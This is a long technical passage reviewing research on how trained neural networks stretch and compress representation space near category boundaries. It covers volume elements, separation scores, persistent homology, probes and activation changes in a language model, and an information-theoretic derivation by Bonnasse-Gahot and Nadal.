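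They first worked out the geometry before training. In an infinitely wide layer with random, normally distributed weights, no direction is special, so the volume element depends only on the distance from the origin. The same is true of deep random networks. The geometry is therefore unrelated to the task unless the categories depend on distance from the origin. Simulations of finite random networks approached this symmetry as the layers became wider.

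Before training, the geometry is symmetric but not flat. With a sigmoidal activation function, the volume element is largest at the origin and decreases with distance from it, so a category boundary that passes through the origin could appear magnified even in an untrained network. A map of a trained network is therefore informative only when compared with a map of the same network before training.

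For the first trained networks, they drew 400 random points in a square and labelled them by whether they lay above or below a sine curve. Networks with one hidden layer of 5, 20 or 250 sigmoid units learned to separate the two groups. Before training, the peaks of the volume element had no clear relation to the sine curve. As the network's boundary took on the shape of the curve, the peaks moved towards it. With 5 units the magnified region followed the curve only roughly, and with 250 units it was a clear ridge close to the boundary.

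A network with three hidden layers of 8 units, trained on the same task, magnified the area near the boundary in all three layers. Most of the learning took place in the first layer, and the later layers increased the contrast between the boundary and the rest of the square. The chain-rule example has the same pattern, with a first layer of moderate contrast feeding a second layer whose steep part lies in the right place. The pattern also resembles the linear probe results, in which categories become readable in the first few layers and more compact in later ones. However, a network this small, trained on a two-dimensional task, is weak evidence about large classifiers.

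Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 2,000 units on MNIST and computed the volume element along paths between pairs of test images. They mixed the images pixel by pixel, so the intermediate images were superimposed digits. Before training, the volume element varied without a clear pattern. After training, it was largest near the middle of the path, roughly where the network's predicted digit changed. On a triangle of mixtures of a 7, a 6 and a 1, it was largest near the centre, where several boundaries met.

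Superimposed digits are unlike anything in the training data, so the result could be specific to unnatural images. To check this, they trained a network only on ordinary MNIST and computed its volume element at ambiguous but realistic digits produced by an image-generating network. On average, the volume element was larger at these images than at ordinary test images for all three digits they examined, 0, 7 and 9. They describe this result as preliminary, but it comes from their only MNIST test that does not depend on a path between two chosen images.

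### Deep networks and training without labels

The deep-network tests used ResNet-34, a network with skip connections, trained on CIFAR-10 to about 92% test accuracy. The volume element of the last hidden layer was again largest near the boundary between a horse and a frog, and between other pairs. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also found this pattern in the outputs of all four of the network's blocks, with the contrast between the boundary and other regions growing from the first block to the last. To save memory, they averaged each block's output down to 512 values, over larger areas in the early blocks than in the late ones. This averaging could account for part of the difference between the blocks.

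Training had two effects, as in the chain-rule example. At the dog, frog and car images examined, the volume element fell during training. Much of the contrast between the boundary and its surroundings may therefore come from compression around ordinary images rather than from expansion at the boundary. The term "magnification" is accurate only relative to the surrounding space.

The magnified areas followed the network's own boundaries, even where these were wrong. On a triangle between three frog photographs, all of which the network classified correctly, the volume element varied only slightly. On a triangle between three aeroplane photographs, the network misclassified part of the triangle as a ship, and the volume element was large near this false boundary.

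The standard version of the test used a ResNet-34 with a smooth activation function, since the theory of metrics assumes one. A network of ReLU units is linear within each of many small regions, so its metric is constant inside a region and jumps at the edges. A repeat of the test with ReLU showed a similar pattern.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 without labels, using Barlow Twins, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's last hidden layer. The classifier reached 70% accuracy on test images, and the volume element was largest near its boundaries. Some of the stretching in ordinary classifiers may therefore come from the structure of the images rather than the labels, as the improvement in separation in Schilling and colleagues' label-free deep belief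 network also suggested.

SimCLR, another method that trains without labels, gave the opposite result, with the volume element smallest near the boundaries. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect that their measurement caused this, because SimCLR places its representations on the surface of a sphere, where only direction matters, while their metric uses straight-line distances. They propose using a metric suited to the sphere but have not tested it. Until someone does, the result is a counterexample to the idea that magnification appears whenever a layer separates categories well.

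It is also unclear whether stretching space near category boundaries improves accuracy. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave this question open and note that a network could become too sensitive to small changes near its boundaries. They also describe a method by Radhakrishnan and colleagues that rescales the input directions by how much they affect the output. Its metric is the same everywhere, so it cannot stretch space more near the boundary than elsewhere, yet on some data sets it was more accurate than fully trained deep networks. So although local stretching is common in trained classifiers, it is not necessary for good classification.

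### Boundaries of features and boundaries of categories

A layer can also stretch space where no category boundary lies. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained small MLPs to classify inputs defined by two angles. Each angle counts as "on" in one half of the circle and "off" in the other, and the category depends on a logical rule, such as AND (both angles are on) or exclusive-or (exactly one is on). The network receives the sine and cosine of each angle, so it must first determine which half each angle is in and then apply the rule.

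Under the AND rule, switching one angle between on and off does not change the category if the other angle is off. The hidden layer still stretched the space near the borders between on and off, while the output layer stretched it only near the borders where the category changes. The hidden layer thus turned each angle into a nearly binary feature, and the output layer combined the features.

A morphed continuum that crosses such a feature border within one category could therefore produce a peak in an early layer. The cat and dog loops controlled for this, because two of their four stretches stayed within a category. The digit continua all ran from one category to another, so a peak in them could come from either a category boundary or a feature border in the same place.

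Brandon and colleagues also compared networks with one and two hidden layers on the exclusive-or task, a rare test of how depth affects local warping. The two networks performed about equally well. In the network with two hidden layers, the first layer stretched the space only at the borders between on and off. In the network with one hidden layer, the stretching followed a more complicated pattern, rising and falling repeatedly, because the same layer had to both detect the features and combine them. Adding a layer thus changed the geometry of the first layer, which is evidence against a fixed pattern for each layer position, at least in networks that are barely deep enough for their task.

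The geometry also depended on training conditions. With small initial weights, networks of 100 hidden units developed a regular geometry that matched the task, and they answered correctly in a region of the input space that was held out of training. With large initial weights, the geometry remained mostly random and the networks failed in that region. When Brandon and colleagues added noise to the angles during training, the networks became less certain near the boundaries and stretched the space there less. A strong peak at a boundary thus reflects how clearly the training data define the boundary, as well as the layer's depth.

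*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports the number of linear regions that ReLU networks form in small two-dimensional windows of equal area. Late in training, two windows at the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two windows away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. In MLPs with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, regions moved away from the training images, and the number left around those images tended to fall more sharply in deeper networks. These counts measure how often the metric changes, not how much the layer stretches the space, so they can supplement the volume element but not replace it.

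### Limits of the measurements

We measure local warping by comparing equal steps between inputs, so the result depends on how we define step size. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* defines warping by comparing a pair of inputs on opposite sides of a boundary with an equally distant pair inside a category. For images, steps can be equal in pixel values or in an autoencoder's code, but steps that are equal by one measure are not generally equal by the other. If a decoder changes the image abruptly at some point, the distance between representations will peak there in every layer. The main safeguards are measuring pixel distances and testing the untrained network on the same images.

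A peak at the boundary between the network's own answers is also partly automatic, because the network computes its answer from the last hidden layer. If the representation there changes mostly within a short part of the continuum, the answer will probably change in that part too. Three findings are more informative: the change is concentrated at all, this concentration is absent before training, and it already appears in earlier layers.

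Paths and planes cover very little of the input space. A path that mixes two images crosses one boundary in the middle, and the images at the ends appear to be far from it. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundaries in the full input space and concluded that they lie close to the images within large, continuous subspaces. An image that seems deep inside its category on a two-dimensional map may therefore be near a boundary in many other directions. Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected the distance and curvature of boundaries much more than architecture or test accuracy did, so maps of networks trained with one method may not apply to networks trained with another.

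Neural distance does not depend on magnitude, so it can miss warping entirely. In the chain-rule example, each layer has a single unit with positive activations, so the neural distance would be zero at every step despite the 446-fold difference in slope. The volume element reflects such changes, but the SimCLR result indicates that it can be misleading when only direction matters.

The volume element has a different problem when a layer has fewer units than the network has inputs. Such a layer must merge some directions of the input space, so the metric is degenerate and √det g is zero everywhere. This would apply to every MLP with 256 units per layer that receives the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used 2,000 units for MNIST, which avoids the problem. For ResNet-34, which reduces 3,072 input values to 512 units, they multiplied only the nonzero eigenvalues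 of the metric (its squared stretching factors along perpendicular directions). The result measures stretching only in the directions that the layer keeps, but discarding the others could be an important part of how the layer compresses a category.

Brandon and colleagues instead used the trace of the metric, which adds the squared stretching factors rather than multiplying them. In their simplest network, a linear one trained on the AND rule, the hidden layer responds almost only to the sum of the two sines. It therefore strongly compresses one direction everywhere, which makes the determinant close to zero. The trace is still largest near the borders between on and off, because a sine changes fastest there. However, one strongly stretched direction can make the trace large even when all the others are compressed.

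Even a valid volume element is hard to interpret in high dimensions. It is the product of the stretching factors in every direction, so on MNIST, which has 784 directions, it can differ ten-billion-fold between two images when the factors differ by an average of only 3%. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues plot its logarithm, which keeps the numbers manageable but does not show whether space stretched a lot in a few directions or a little in many.

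The volume element is also hard to compute. With longer training, some eigenvalues in the MNIST network can fall below 10⁻³²⁰, close to the smallest number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can represent. Discarding them would avoid numerical errors but could also hide the magnification. For a network with 50 layers, computing the exact volume element at a single image needed more than 80 gigabytes of memory, more than any one graphics processor offered at the time, so ResNet-34 was the largest network studied. Neural distance requires only the activations, so it is practical in much larger networks.

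## What separation in a layer says about the categories a network has learned

A separation score only describes where the items lie in a layer, so a good score doesn't prove that the network formed its categories there or relies on them to choose an answer. The categories may already have formed clusters in the images, or the separation may lie along directions that later layers don't use. The separation may also not hold for categories outside the training set.

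### Separation without labels

Schilling and colleagues found that the MNIST digits separated even in a deep belief network trained without labels, though the GDV worsened again after about 30 layers. They suggest that layers trained to reproduce their input compress it into fewer effective dimensions, which draws similar images together. They think the later loss of separation is "over-generalizing". Training without labels does not penalize a network for merging a 4 with a 9, so its last layers may merge digits that earlier ones kept apart. Separation did not worsen when they used only a subset of the digits, which supports this explanation.

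The researchers also reconstructed a typical image of each digit from each layer. For every test image, they set the most active tenth of a layer's units to 1 and the rest to 0, passed this pattern back to the pixels, and averaged the results for each digit. The averages were blurry in layers 1 and 5, became clearer up to about layer 30, and then blurred again. This pattern matches the GDV curve, but it does not show that the network itself had sorted the images into ten groups, because the researchers used the labels to decide which images to average.

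The GDV can improve without any learning. When Schilling and colleagues multiplied their artificial data sets by 10 and applied a sigmoid function, the average GDV improved by 0.031. That is nearly half the 0.07 improvement in their trained CIFAR-10 networks, though the artificial data had far fewer dimensions. Applying a random weight matrix and then the same function worsened the GDV by 0.011.

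Separation is stronger evidence that a network has learned categories when the labels group items that do not resemble each other. For example, a layer that separates odd digits from even ones has to put a 1 with a 3 and apart from a 4, although the digits' shapes give little reason to group them that way.

### Categories outside the training set

A layer that has learned general features of objects should also separate categories it was not trained on. Schilling and colleagues tested a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with photographs from Caltech-101, which has different categories, but the GDV never entered the phase of rapid improvement. It dropped sharply near the end, then got worse again in the output layer, whose units represent ImageNet's categories. Schilling and colleagues attribute these results to both the complexity of the photographs and the mismatch between the two sets of categories.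 Distinguishing these explanations would require the GDV curve for the same network on ImageNet's own categories.

Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, compared trained and new categories within the same networks. They further trained six image networks, pre-trained on ImageNet, on 15 categories of CIFAR-100 and held out five kinds of flower. In each layer, they grouped the images by distance without using labels and scored how well the groups matched the true categories, from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). The best layer of each network scored between 0.71 and 0.84 on the trained categories, but only between 0.04 and 0.26 on the flowers.

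Classification accuracy did not predict the second score. Two of the networks, ViT and Swin, correctly classified 97% and 95% of images from the trained categories but scored 0.26 and 0.04 on the flowers. The flowers were still partly separable, since linear probes trained on 500 labelled flower images reached 90% accuracy in ViT and 67% in Swin, compared with 20% for guessing. Part of the gap between trained and new categories may also come from the choice of flowers, which look more alike than most CIFAR-100 categories. The gap was smaller when Dyballa and colleagues used Chinese calligraphy and held out five calligraphers.

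The best layer for new categories depended on the network. It came early in ViT and at the end in Swin, and was usually the same for both data sets. This complicates Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's proposal to use the categoricality index to decide which layers to keep when adapting a network to a new task. They take a high index to mean that a layer is specialized for the old categories. That may be true on average, but a layer's position alone does not indicate how specialized it is.

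A mathematical theory explains why compact categories can make new ones harder to learn. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, consider a nearest-mean classifier that sees only m examples of each of two new categories. If the categories are equally large and their variation does not line up with the difference between their means, the theory reduces to

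error ≈ H(½ · d² · √(mD)).

Here d is the distance between the two category means divided by the categories' radius, and D is the number of dimensions along which items of a category vary substantially. H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. With one example per category and d² = 0.25, the error falls from 31% when D is 16 to 16% when D is 64. The mean of a few examples is a poor estimate of the true mean, but when D is large, most of the estimation error is in directions that do not affect the choice between the two categories.

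Low dimension has the opposite effect on how easily a linear classifier can separate many categories. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, ask how many dimensions a random projection must keep for P categories to stay linearly separable at least half the time. The answer is

N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)),

where D and R are versions of dimension and radius that give more weight to the points that matter most for classification. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 as each category collapses to a point. Halving D halves the number of dimensions needed, if R and Ψ stay the same. A network can therefore make its trained categories easier to separate in a way that makes new ones harder to learn.

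Chou and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight penalties and optimizers. All the networks classified more than 99% of the training images and 88% to 95% of the test images correctly. They then trained linear probes on the last hidden layer to recognize categories from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Networks whose CIFAR-10 categories had low dimension and low utility did worse on the new categories. Test accuracy and measures of neural collapse predicted these differences less consistently.

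They also examined 20 widely used architectures, each available in two versions trained on ImageNet, with the newer version always more accurate on ImageNet. For 14 architectures, dimension and utility both favoured the same version, and that version did better on new data in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. For the largest vision transformer, however, choosing the version that both measures favoured was right on only one of nine data sets. This rule also did not extend to corrupted images of the trained categories, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. High dimension is useful only in trained networks, since untrained ones have very high dimension and generalize poorly.

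*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reports a similar failure in networks whose features changed most during training. After learning CIFAR-10, these networks did badly on CIFAR-100, while their accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself followed a different pattern. All this evidence is about the last hidden layer, and it agrees with the loss of accuracy on new categories in the tunnel.

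### Separation and errors on new images

Separation can be too great even for the categories a network was trained on. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024, *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalization*) trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 20 units to tell odd from even digits in 8,192 MNIST images. After every pass through the images, they scaled each hidden representation to length 1, then measured the distance between the two category means and each category's radius, the root-mean-square distance of its items from their mean.

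For the first 12 to 15 passes through the training data, the categories shrank and moved apart. Then they slowly expanded and moved closer together, though they ended better separated than before training. The turning point came at about the same training error, roughly 10%, regardless of the starting weights, the optimizer or the sample of images. The same reversal appeared on Fashion-MNIST, on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), and with a deeper network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, where the categories' radius changed by only a few percent.

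By the turning point, the network classified about nine-tenths of the images correctly. Ciceri and colleagues call the rest "stragglers". To reduce the loss further, training had to move the stragglers to the correct side of the boundary, which made the other images less tightly clustered. When Ciceri and colleagues removed the roughly 800 stragglers and trained again, the categories kept separating throughout training. Removing the same number of random images did not eliminate the turning point. About 85% of the stragglers were the same in runs from two random starting points, compared with 9% for random sets of the same size. Networks trained on random labels had no turning point.

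The link to overfitting is less direct. Networks trained without the stragglers separated their training categories more tightly, but made more errors on test images than networks trained without the same number of random images. This is consistent with the idea that some mixing helps a network generalize, as Frosst and colleagues also found when they rewarded entanglement. But the stragglers are also the unusual examples that define the boundary, so removing them might increase the error regardless of separation. When Ciceri and colleagues added strong noise to the test images, removing the stragglers reduced the error. They conclude that some stragglers help generalization a great deal and others harm it.

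This renewed mixing does not contradict neural collapse, because it began while the network still misclassified about a tenth of its training images, whereas neural collapse occurs after the network has learned them all. Ciceri and colleagues measured only the first hidden layer, even in deeper networks, and they note that layers nearer the output behave differently. The effect also disappeared when the initial weights were very large. The result therefore concerns small MLPs and early layers, and it does not establish a best amount of separation for every layer.

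### The shape of a category

Topological methods can show whether a category forms one cluster, several clusters or a ring, which average distances cannot. In one such method, persistent homology, researchers link every pair of points closer together than a chosen scale, then count the separate pieces and loops in the resulting graph. They repeat this at larger and larger scales. Features that last over a wide range of scales probably reflect the shape of the data, and short-lived ones are probably noise.

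Paluzo-Hidalgo (2025), in *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons*, applied it to an MLP trained to separate two concentric circles of points. Both circles have their mean at the centre, so scores based on category means fail, as in the exclusive-or example. The network had one hidden layer of three units and classified every point correctly. In the input, one loop lasted from scale 0.12 to 0.72 and the other from 0.17 to 0.45. The hidden layer also had two long-lasting loops, from 0.18 to 0.43 and from 0.20 to 0.42.

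When Paluzo-Hidalgo followed the same points from layer to layer, only one of the two circles carried over. The other disappeared, and a new loop formed in the hidden layer, so it looks as if both circles survived. One category also included two separate groups, of two points and one point, that joined its main cluster of 147 only in the output layer. Those three points out of 150 would hardly change an average distance.

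In a second test, an MLP classified fetal heart recordings as normal or concerning from 21 measurements of each. With hidden layers of 32, 16, 8 and 4 units, the number of clusters and loops changed only in the first three layers. Paluzo-Hidalgo concluded that the network was larger than necessary and trained one with a single hidden layer of 32 units, which reached 96% accuracy. That layer grouped the data into three clusters, and the two largest each contained almost only one category. Later layers may still be useful when the number of clusters stays the same, though, because they may compress the clusters or move them apart.

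These clusters are pure partly because of how the method builds them. To make the layers comparable, Paluzo-Hidalgo links two points in one layer only if they are also linked in the next and end up in the same output group. Points in different output groups therefore can't share a cluster in any earlier layer. The method can show that a network reaches one answer through several groups of items, but not whether an early layer still mixes the categories.

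Counts of loops and clusters also depend on the technique. In 2020, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim found that the first layers of well-trained networks quickly removed such features from artificial data. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced this rapid loss, but found a slower one on all three data sets when it used a different calculation. Persistent homology also depends on size, so it misses loops that have shrunk below the chosen scale. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) rescales the distances in every layer to reduce this problem, and analyses one category at a time so that their shapes do not mix. Even then, as *HOLE* (2025) points out, the usual diagrams do not record which items belong to which cluster, so they cannot show whether the clusters match the categories.

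### Whether the network uses the separation

A layer can separate categories along a direction that has no effect on the output. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 0 for category A and 1 for category B, and the second is 0 for A and 10 for B. If the next layer gives the first unit a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, the output depends only on the first unit. But almost all of the Euclidean distance between the categories comes from the second unit, and a linear probe could classify perfectly from that unit alone.

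Early separation can limit what later layers achieve. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) trained convolutional networks one layer at a time, attaching a temporary classifier to each new layer. With the simplest temporary classifier, linear separability increased faster in the early layers but levelled off at a lower value than with deeper ones. Training an early layer to separate the categories immediately can thus discard information that later layers would have used.

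The most direct test is to change a layer's activations and see whether the output changes. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* did this in one language model, after measuring how six models represent numbers. The models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Their layers pass information between tokens and add their results to a running total.

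In all six models, numbers on opposite sides of 10 were farther apart in the middle layers than their sizes alone would predict. No comparable effect appeared around 15 or at the boundary between hot and cold temperatures. Yet only two models could reliably sort the numbers by how many digits they had when asked. The extra distance probably comes from the way numbers are written, and a model can have it without being able to name the category. The boundary at 10 was still reflected in the outputs of five models. When they chose the larger of two numbers, their confidence was higher if the pair crossed the boundary than if it did not, for pairs with the same ratio.

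The activation test used one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The study trained a linear probe in each layer to find a direction that separated numbers below 10 from the rest. It then moved the activations along this direction and measured how much the shift changed the model's confidence about which number was larger. As a control, it moved them by the same amount in ten random directions.

| Layer | Change in confidence, category direction | Change in confidence, random directions |
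|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The category geometry was clearest around layer 23, where the effect was less than a tenth of its size at layer 5. The effect was to raise confidence at layer 5 and lower it at layer 8. The study concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones doing the computation.

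The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks in the table. The size of each change depended on the length of the probe's weight vector. A probe needs smaller weights when two groups are far apart, so the changes were probably smallest in the layers with the clearest separation. Random changes of the same size also had less effect in later layers. Still, even in layers 16 to 27, the category direction had at least ten times as much effect as a random one. The task, comparing the sizes of two numbers, also does not require knowing how many digits they have.

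Only part of this result can apply to an MLP. By the middle layers, a transformer may have copied the information it needs to other positions in the text, so changing the original position has little effect. In an MLP, everything that reaches the output has to pass through every layer, so every layer of an accurate MLP must contain some usable difference between the categories. But as the example of the two units shows, the differences that a probe or a distance score picks up may not be the ones the next layer uses. Running the same activation test on MLPs, with changes scaled to the distance between the categories in each layer, would help show whether they are.

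### Comparisons with the brain

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal compare the increase in categorical effects across layers to differences between brain areas. They cite Bidelman and colleagues (2013), whose recordings showed that brainstem activity followed a series of vowels continuously, while the vowel categories shaped later activity in the cortex. In humans and monkeys, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2008) found categorical responses in the inferior temporal cortex, an area late in the visual pathway, but not in the early visual cortex. Freedman and colleagues (2003) found still stronger category effects in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that sorted images into categories.

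Freedman and colleagues compared responses to pairs of images one neuron at a time. When the same team later analysed whole populations of neurons, they found more information about the categories in the inferior temporal cortex than the earlier analysis had suggested. A difference between two areas on a single-neuron score may therefore partly reflect how the information is spread among the neurons in each area.

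Li and colleagues compare how well networks and brains learn new categories from a few examples. Performance improved from layer to layer in a trained ResNet50 and along the monkey visual pathway, from a model of the first visual area to recordings from V4, an intermediate area, and then from the inferior temporal cortex. But the geometry of the representations differed. In ResNet50, the number of dimensions along which an object's representations varied grew sharply in the early layers and shrank in the later ones. In the monkey pathway, it fell on the way to V4 and rose again in the inferior temporal cortex.

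## Why learning categories expands the space near their boundaries

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) derive the stretching of hidden-layer space near category boundaries as a by-product of lowering the cross-entropy loss in a network with noisy activations. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it rewards this stretching only indirectly. The noise makes neighbouring inputs harder to tell apart, which harms classification most where a small change in the input changes the likely category. Stretching the space there reduces the harm.

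### The loss splits into coding and decoding

The derivation starts from mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about an item's category Y is its entropy, H[Y] = −Σ P_y ln P_y, where P_y is the frequency of category y. Two equally frequent categories give an entropy of 0.693, and ten give 2.303. If R stands for the activations of a layer, H[Y|R] is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows them. The mutual information is the difference:

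I[Y,R] = H[Y] − H[Y|R].

If two categories are equally frequent, and for each input the activations make one of them 90% likely, the remaining uncertainty is 0.325 nats. The activations therefore carry 0.368 of the 0.693 nats needed to determine the category.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal average the loss over the whole distribution of possible inputs instead of a finite training set. With R as the last hidden layer, the average loss is then exactly the sum of two parts:

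average loss = H[Y|R] + average of Σ_y P(y|r) ln (P(y|r) / g_y(r)).

Here P(y|r) is the true probability of category y given the activations r, and g_y(r) is the network's output. The second part, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero only when the output equals the true probability. In the example, an output layer that always gave 70% and 30% instead of 90% and 10% would have an average loss of 0.441, of which 0.325 is remaining uncertainty and 0.116 is decoding error.

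Only the output layer does the decoding. The hidden layers affect the first part, H[Y|R]. Because the data fix H[Y], lowering H[Y|R] is the same as raising the mutual information I[Y,R]. Training on cross-entropy therefore pushes the hidden layers to preserve as much information about the category as possible in the last hidden layer, which Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal call the last coding layer.

### Two kinds of sensitivity

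To relate information to geometry, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal assume that the input differences relevant to category lie along a few dimensions x, such as the position on a continuum from a 4 to a 9. They then compare two forms of Fisher information at each x. Fisher information measures how sharply a probability distribution changes when x changes slightly.

Categorical Fisher information describes the data, whatever the network:

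F_cat(x) = Σ_y P′(y|x)² / P(y|x),

where P(y|x) is the probability that an input at x belongs to category y, and P′ is its slope. It is large where a small step changes the likely category.

Neural Fisher information describes how sharply the distribution of a layer's noisy activations changes with x. If unit i has the average activation f_i(x), and every unit has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

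F_code(x) = (1/σ²) Σᵢ fᵢ′(x)².

F_code is the metric JᵀJ for a single input dimension, multiplied by 1/σ², so it is large where the layer stretches the space. Its inverse is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of x from the activations can have. A unit with a slope of 2 and noise of 0.1 has an F_code of 400, so an unbiased estimate of x from this unit alone has a standard deviation of at least 0.05. A hundred such units lower this minimum to 0.005, so adding units has the same effect as reducing noise.

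### The coding cost

When a layer has many units or little noise, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that

I[Y,R] = I[Y,X] − ½ ∫ (F_cat(x) / F_code(x)) P(x) dx,

where P(x) is how often inputs occur at x. The first term depends on which dimensions the network has picked out of the input, and is largest if they contain everything relevant to the category. The second term is the coding cost. It is half the average ratio of the two Fisher quantities.

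Noise makes an input at x look like one at x + δ, where the variance of δ is about 1/F_code. Mistaking x for x + δ changes the category probabilities, which adds about ½ F_cat δ² to the loss. The average added loss at x is therefore ½ F_cat / F_code. Imprecision in a layer adds little loss deep inside a category, where F_cat is near zero, but adds more near a boundary.

Without a constraint, the best solution would be to make F_code as large as possible everywhere, for example by scaling up all the activations while the noise stays the same. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal therefore minimize the cost under a constraint. The best F_code is proportional to the square root of F_cat if the constraint fixes the average of F_code, and to F_cat itself if it fixes the average of ln F_code. Fixing the average of ln F_code limits how much information the layer carries about x, which for low noise grows as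 half that average.

Real networks are not trained under either constraint. Penalties on large weights, bounded activation functions and dropout noise that grows with the activations probably have a similar effect, but nobody has derived the constraint they impose. The theory predicts that sensitivity rises and falls with F_cat, but not by how much.

### Two overlapping categories

The one-dimensional task that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used in 2021, with two equally frequent categories centred on −0.5 and 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 each, is simple enough to calculate by hand. The logarithm of the odds that an input belongs to the right-hand category is

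((x + 0.5)² − (x − 0.5)²) / (2 · 0.25) = 4x,

so the probability p of that category is sigmoid(4x). Its slope is 4p(1 − p), and the formula for F_cat reduces to 16p(1 − p). The last two columns of the table give the best neural sensitivity under each constraint, relative to its value at the boundary.

| x | Probability of right-hand category | F_cat | Best F_code, average fixed | Best F_code, average logarithm fixed |
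|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (boundary) | 0.50 | 4.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.68 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 0.998 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Category membership is about 14 times as sensitive to x at the boundary as at x = 1. Under the logarithmic constraint, the best layer's sensitivity, F_code, is also 14 times as high at the boundary, but under the other constraint it is less than 4 times as high. Distances in the layer grow with the square root of F_code, so the layer stretches space at the boundary 3.8 times as much as at x = 1 under the logarithmic constraint, and 1.9 times as much under the other.

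Warping has a modest benefit in this example because the categories overlap so much that a large share of the inputs lies near the boundary. The best layer's coding cost is 18% lower than a uniformly sensitive layer's when both have the same average sensitivity, and 41% lower when both have the same average logarithm of sensitivity. If each category's standard deviation were half as large, the 18% reduction would become 73%, because most of a uniform layer's sensitivity would go to inputs whose category is already clear.

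### Why the peak can miss the boundary

For two categories, F_cat is the product of p(1 − p) and the squared slope of the log odds. The first factor is largest at the boundary, where p is one half. The second is constant if the categories are bell-shaped with the same spread, as in the example above, so the peak of F_cat lies on the boundary. If one category varies more, the slope of the log odds changes with x, so the peak shifts towards the more variable category.

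Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal work through two cases with category centres at −1 and 1. With standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, their formulas put the boundary at x = −0.09 and the peak at about 0.01. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak at 0.81, where the more variable category already has a probability of 72%. They describe the shift from the boundary to the peak as typically small, but note that it can be large if one category is much more variable than the other. Their description of the shift as small fits the first case better than the second, where the shift is more than a quarter of the distance between the centres.

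With several dimensions, both Fisher quantities become matrices, so direction matters as well as location. For two categories, F_cat is nonzero in only one direction at each point, the one in which the category probabilities change fastest. At the boundary, this direction is perpendicular to the boundary. For M categories there are at most M − 1 such directions at any point, or nine for ten digits. A layer can compress all other directions without losing information about the category, which explains why trained layers stretch space across a boundary more than along it.

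### Do trained networks match the prediction?

Testing the match directly requires knowing the true category probabilities. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal knew these probabilities in their experiment with three bell-shaped categories in two dimensions, so they could map both matrices. They added noise to the last hidden layer of the MLP, with variance proportional to each unit's average activation. After training, both matrices were largest at the category boundaries, in the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

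The researchers compared the maps by eye, after rescaling each matrix separately. The maps therefore confirm where and in which direction the layer is most sensitive, but they do not confirm that the two matrices are proportional, and they cannot show which constraint applied to the network.

Because the true probabilities for handwritten digits are unknown, the researchers compared neural Fisher information on MNIST with the network's own output probabilities along continua from a 4 to a 9 and from a 1 to a 7. In MLPs with two and four hidden layers, neural Fisher information peaked near the boundary after training but not before. These results support the predicted peak but do not test the match between the two quantities.

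Any accurate network must be somewhat sensitive at the boundary. The outputs depend on x only through the activations, so F_code cannot be lower than the Fisher information of the network's average outputs. In the example with two categories, an accurate network needs an F_code of at least 4 at the boundary, whether or not it minimizes the coding cost. The distinctive prediction is that sensitivity should be low inside the categories.

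The argument depends on noise. A network without noise that never gives two different inputs the same activations loses no information about the category, so its coding cost is zero however its layers stretch or compress the space. Yet in the 2021 experiments the categoricality index rose from layer to layer even without dropout, so noise cannot fully explain category separation. The form of the noise matters less, as long as it is independent between units. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that, for a single unit with weak noise, replacing Gaussian noise with another kind changes the coding cost only by a constant factor. If the noise is correlated between units, a network could also gain precision near a boundary by changing the noise there instead of stretching the space.

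The theory also assumes that categories overlap, so that some inputs are truly ambiguous, but few photographs of cats and dogs are ambiguous in this way. When the category of almost every input is certain, F_cat is close to zero on nearly all the data, and the theory predicts little about the space between the categories.

### What follows for depth

No layer can contain more information about the category than the one before it. If R¹ to Rᴸ are the activations of successive hidden layers and S is the input,

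I[Y,Rᴸ] ≤ … ≤ I[Y,R²] ≤ I[Y,R¹] ≤ I[Y,S].

This is the data-processing inequality.

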